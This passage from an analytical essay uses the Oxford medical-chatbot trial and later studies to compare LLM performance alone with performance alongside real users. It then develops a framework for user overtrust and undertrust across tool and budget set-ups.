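The largest gap in these studies between a model's performance alone and its performance with users comes from a trial led by the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use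 at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

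In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because users left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

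People then often failed to pick out the right condition from the conversation. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some of the final drop comes from the scoring, because a shorter list is less likely to contain at least one relevant condition.

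Patients may also find it hard to tell good medical advice from bad. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude quite differently, but ten lay people rated all three models favourably. These samples are too small to show how patients in general would judge the answers.

#### Evidence from newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and they consider it unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap. Later tests of newer models offer indirect evidence. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) responds to a report that ChatGPT Health had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In that evaluation, the model had to choose from four lettered options and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro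 and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, both in exam format and as patient-style messages, and attributed the failures to the exam format. No members of the public took part, so the study can't show whether people would now get better results.

Newer chatbots may also get more of the missing details from users. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. This could raise users' success rates considerably, because gathering the facts is a large part of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached their final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients from the referral letter and history alone. The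 models that scored 94.9% in the Oxford trial had received a complete history written by doctors.

#### Which figure should users expect?

Someone about to describe their own symptoms to one of these models should expect a result close to 34.5%. The 94.9% figure is the right reference point for someone who can supply a full and accurate case description, as a doctor might. Developers can also infer from it that medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. Someone who wants to know whether the right condition will come up at all should expect roughly 70%.

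These figures describe what happened, not what participants expected, so they don't show that participants overtrusted the models. A participant who expected to succeed one time in three was well calibrated. The comparison with the control group supports the claim that anyone who expected these models to help them identify a condition better than their usual methods expected too much, on average, regardless of what the models could do alone.

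Simulated users are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. When Bean and colleagues had another language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results in different scenarios didn't predict those of real people. Neither did the models' scores on medical exam questions.

### When the direction of the error is settled

In a hypothetical example, a user expects a model to succeed at 70% of their tasks. Its real success rate is 55% in a plain chat window, 80% with tools, and 92% with tools and a high budget.

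| Set-up | Success rate | Error when the user expects 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 55% | +15 points (overtrust) |
| With tools | 80% | −10 points (undertrust) |
| With tools and a high budget | 92% | −22 points (undertrust) |

The general rule follows from the formula *M(s) = E − R(s)*. Let *L* be the lowest success rate in any relevant set-up and *H* the highest. Since every *R(s)* lies between *L* and *H*, every error lies between two limits:

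*E − H ≤ M(s) ≤ E − L*

If *E* is above *H*, both limits are positive, and the user overtrusts the model in every relevant set-up. If *E* is below *L*, both are negative, and the user undertrusts it in every one. If *E* is between *L* and *H*, the user overtrusts the model in at least one set-up and undertrusts it in at least one other. In the example, a user who expects 95% overtrusts the model by 3 to 40 points, and one who expects 50% undertrusts it by 5 to 42. For any expectation between 55% and 92%, the direction of the error depends on the set-up.

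The rule depends on which set-ups are relevant, and the user's situation often decides this. If an employer blocks tools and large budgets, only the plain chat window matters, and a user who expects a 70% success rate overtrusts the model by 15 points. If the user instead does 60% of their tasks in plain chat and 40% with tools, their average success rate is 65%, and they overtrust the model by 5 points. A wide range is a problem mainly for researchers who don't know how participants use a model, or who ask about "AI" without naming a set-up.

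A better scaffold might also raise the top of the range, *H*, to 97%, and the user who expects 95% would then no longer overtrust the model in every set-up. Any claim that someone expects more than the model could ever achieve is therefore provisional. Measurement error widens the range too. If each success rate could be 5 points too high or too low, the range in the example runs from 50% to 97%.

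Researchers can compare users' expectations without knowing the model's true success rate. If one user expects 80% and another 70% from the same model in the same set-up, their signed errors (expectation minus success rate) differ by 10 points whatever the success rate is. Researchers can therefore show that a description or a longer explanation raised expectations, but whether this improved calibration depends on the success rate. If the model succeeds 55% of the time in the plain chat window and 80% with tools, raising an expectation from 70% to 75% increases the overestimate in the chat window from 15 points to 20, but reduces the underestimate with tools from 10 points to 5.

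### Two errors and their remedies

Someone can trust a model too much as they use it now and also underestimate what it could do for them. The user in the example expects a 70% success rate from the plain chat window, where they will get 55%. They may also believe that tools would make no difference, although tools would raise their success rate to 80%.

To correct the first error, the user needs information about their own set-up. Quoting the 92% figure would make the error worse. The user could try the model on 20 of their own tasks and count the successes, or the developer could publish success rates at default settings. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording that reflects the model's uncertainty can help with single answers. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest statements about a system's limits and small obstacles, such as an extra click, that make people stop and think before they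 accept an output.

Correcting the second error requires instruction or better access. The user may need to learn that the tools exist, how to switch them on or how to describe a task. Software can help by completing a half-written request or asking for missing details. In an interview reported by The Star, Bean said that users shouldn't necessarily have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask for information as doctors do. A warning that the model is often wrong would not correct the second error, and might discourage the user from trying the tools.

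Each remedy can leave the other error in place. If the user learns that the model succeeds only 55% of the time in the plain window, they may conclude that it isn't worth using. If they switch on the tools but still expect 70%, they will undertrust the model by 10 percentage points and may check more of its work than they need to.

Settling for a lower success rate is sometimes reasonable. Suppose each success is worth €4 to the user. Tools add 25 percentage points to the success rate, which is worth €1 per task, and a high budget adds another 12 points, worth €0.48. If the tools cost €0.20 per task and the high budget costs a further €1, the user does best with the tools and the ordinary budget. They would then be right to expect 80% success, even though the same model can reach 92% with the high budget.

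Most studies use a single question about how good or trustworthy a system is, so they can't tell these errors apart. Researchers could instead ask people how many of their next ten tasks the model will complete as they use it now, and how many it would complete with tools switched on. They could then run the model both ways on the same kind of tasks. A user who answered seven to both questions would overestimate the first result by about one and a half tasks and underestimate the second by one.
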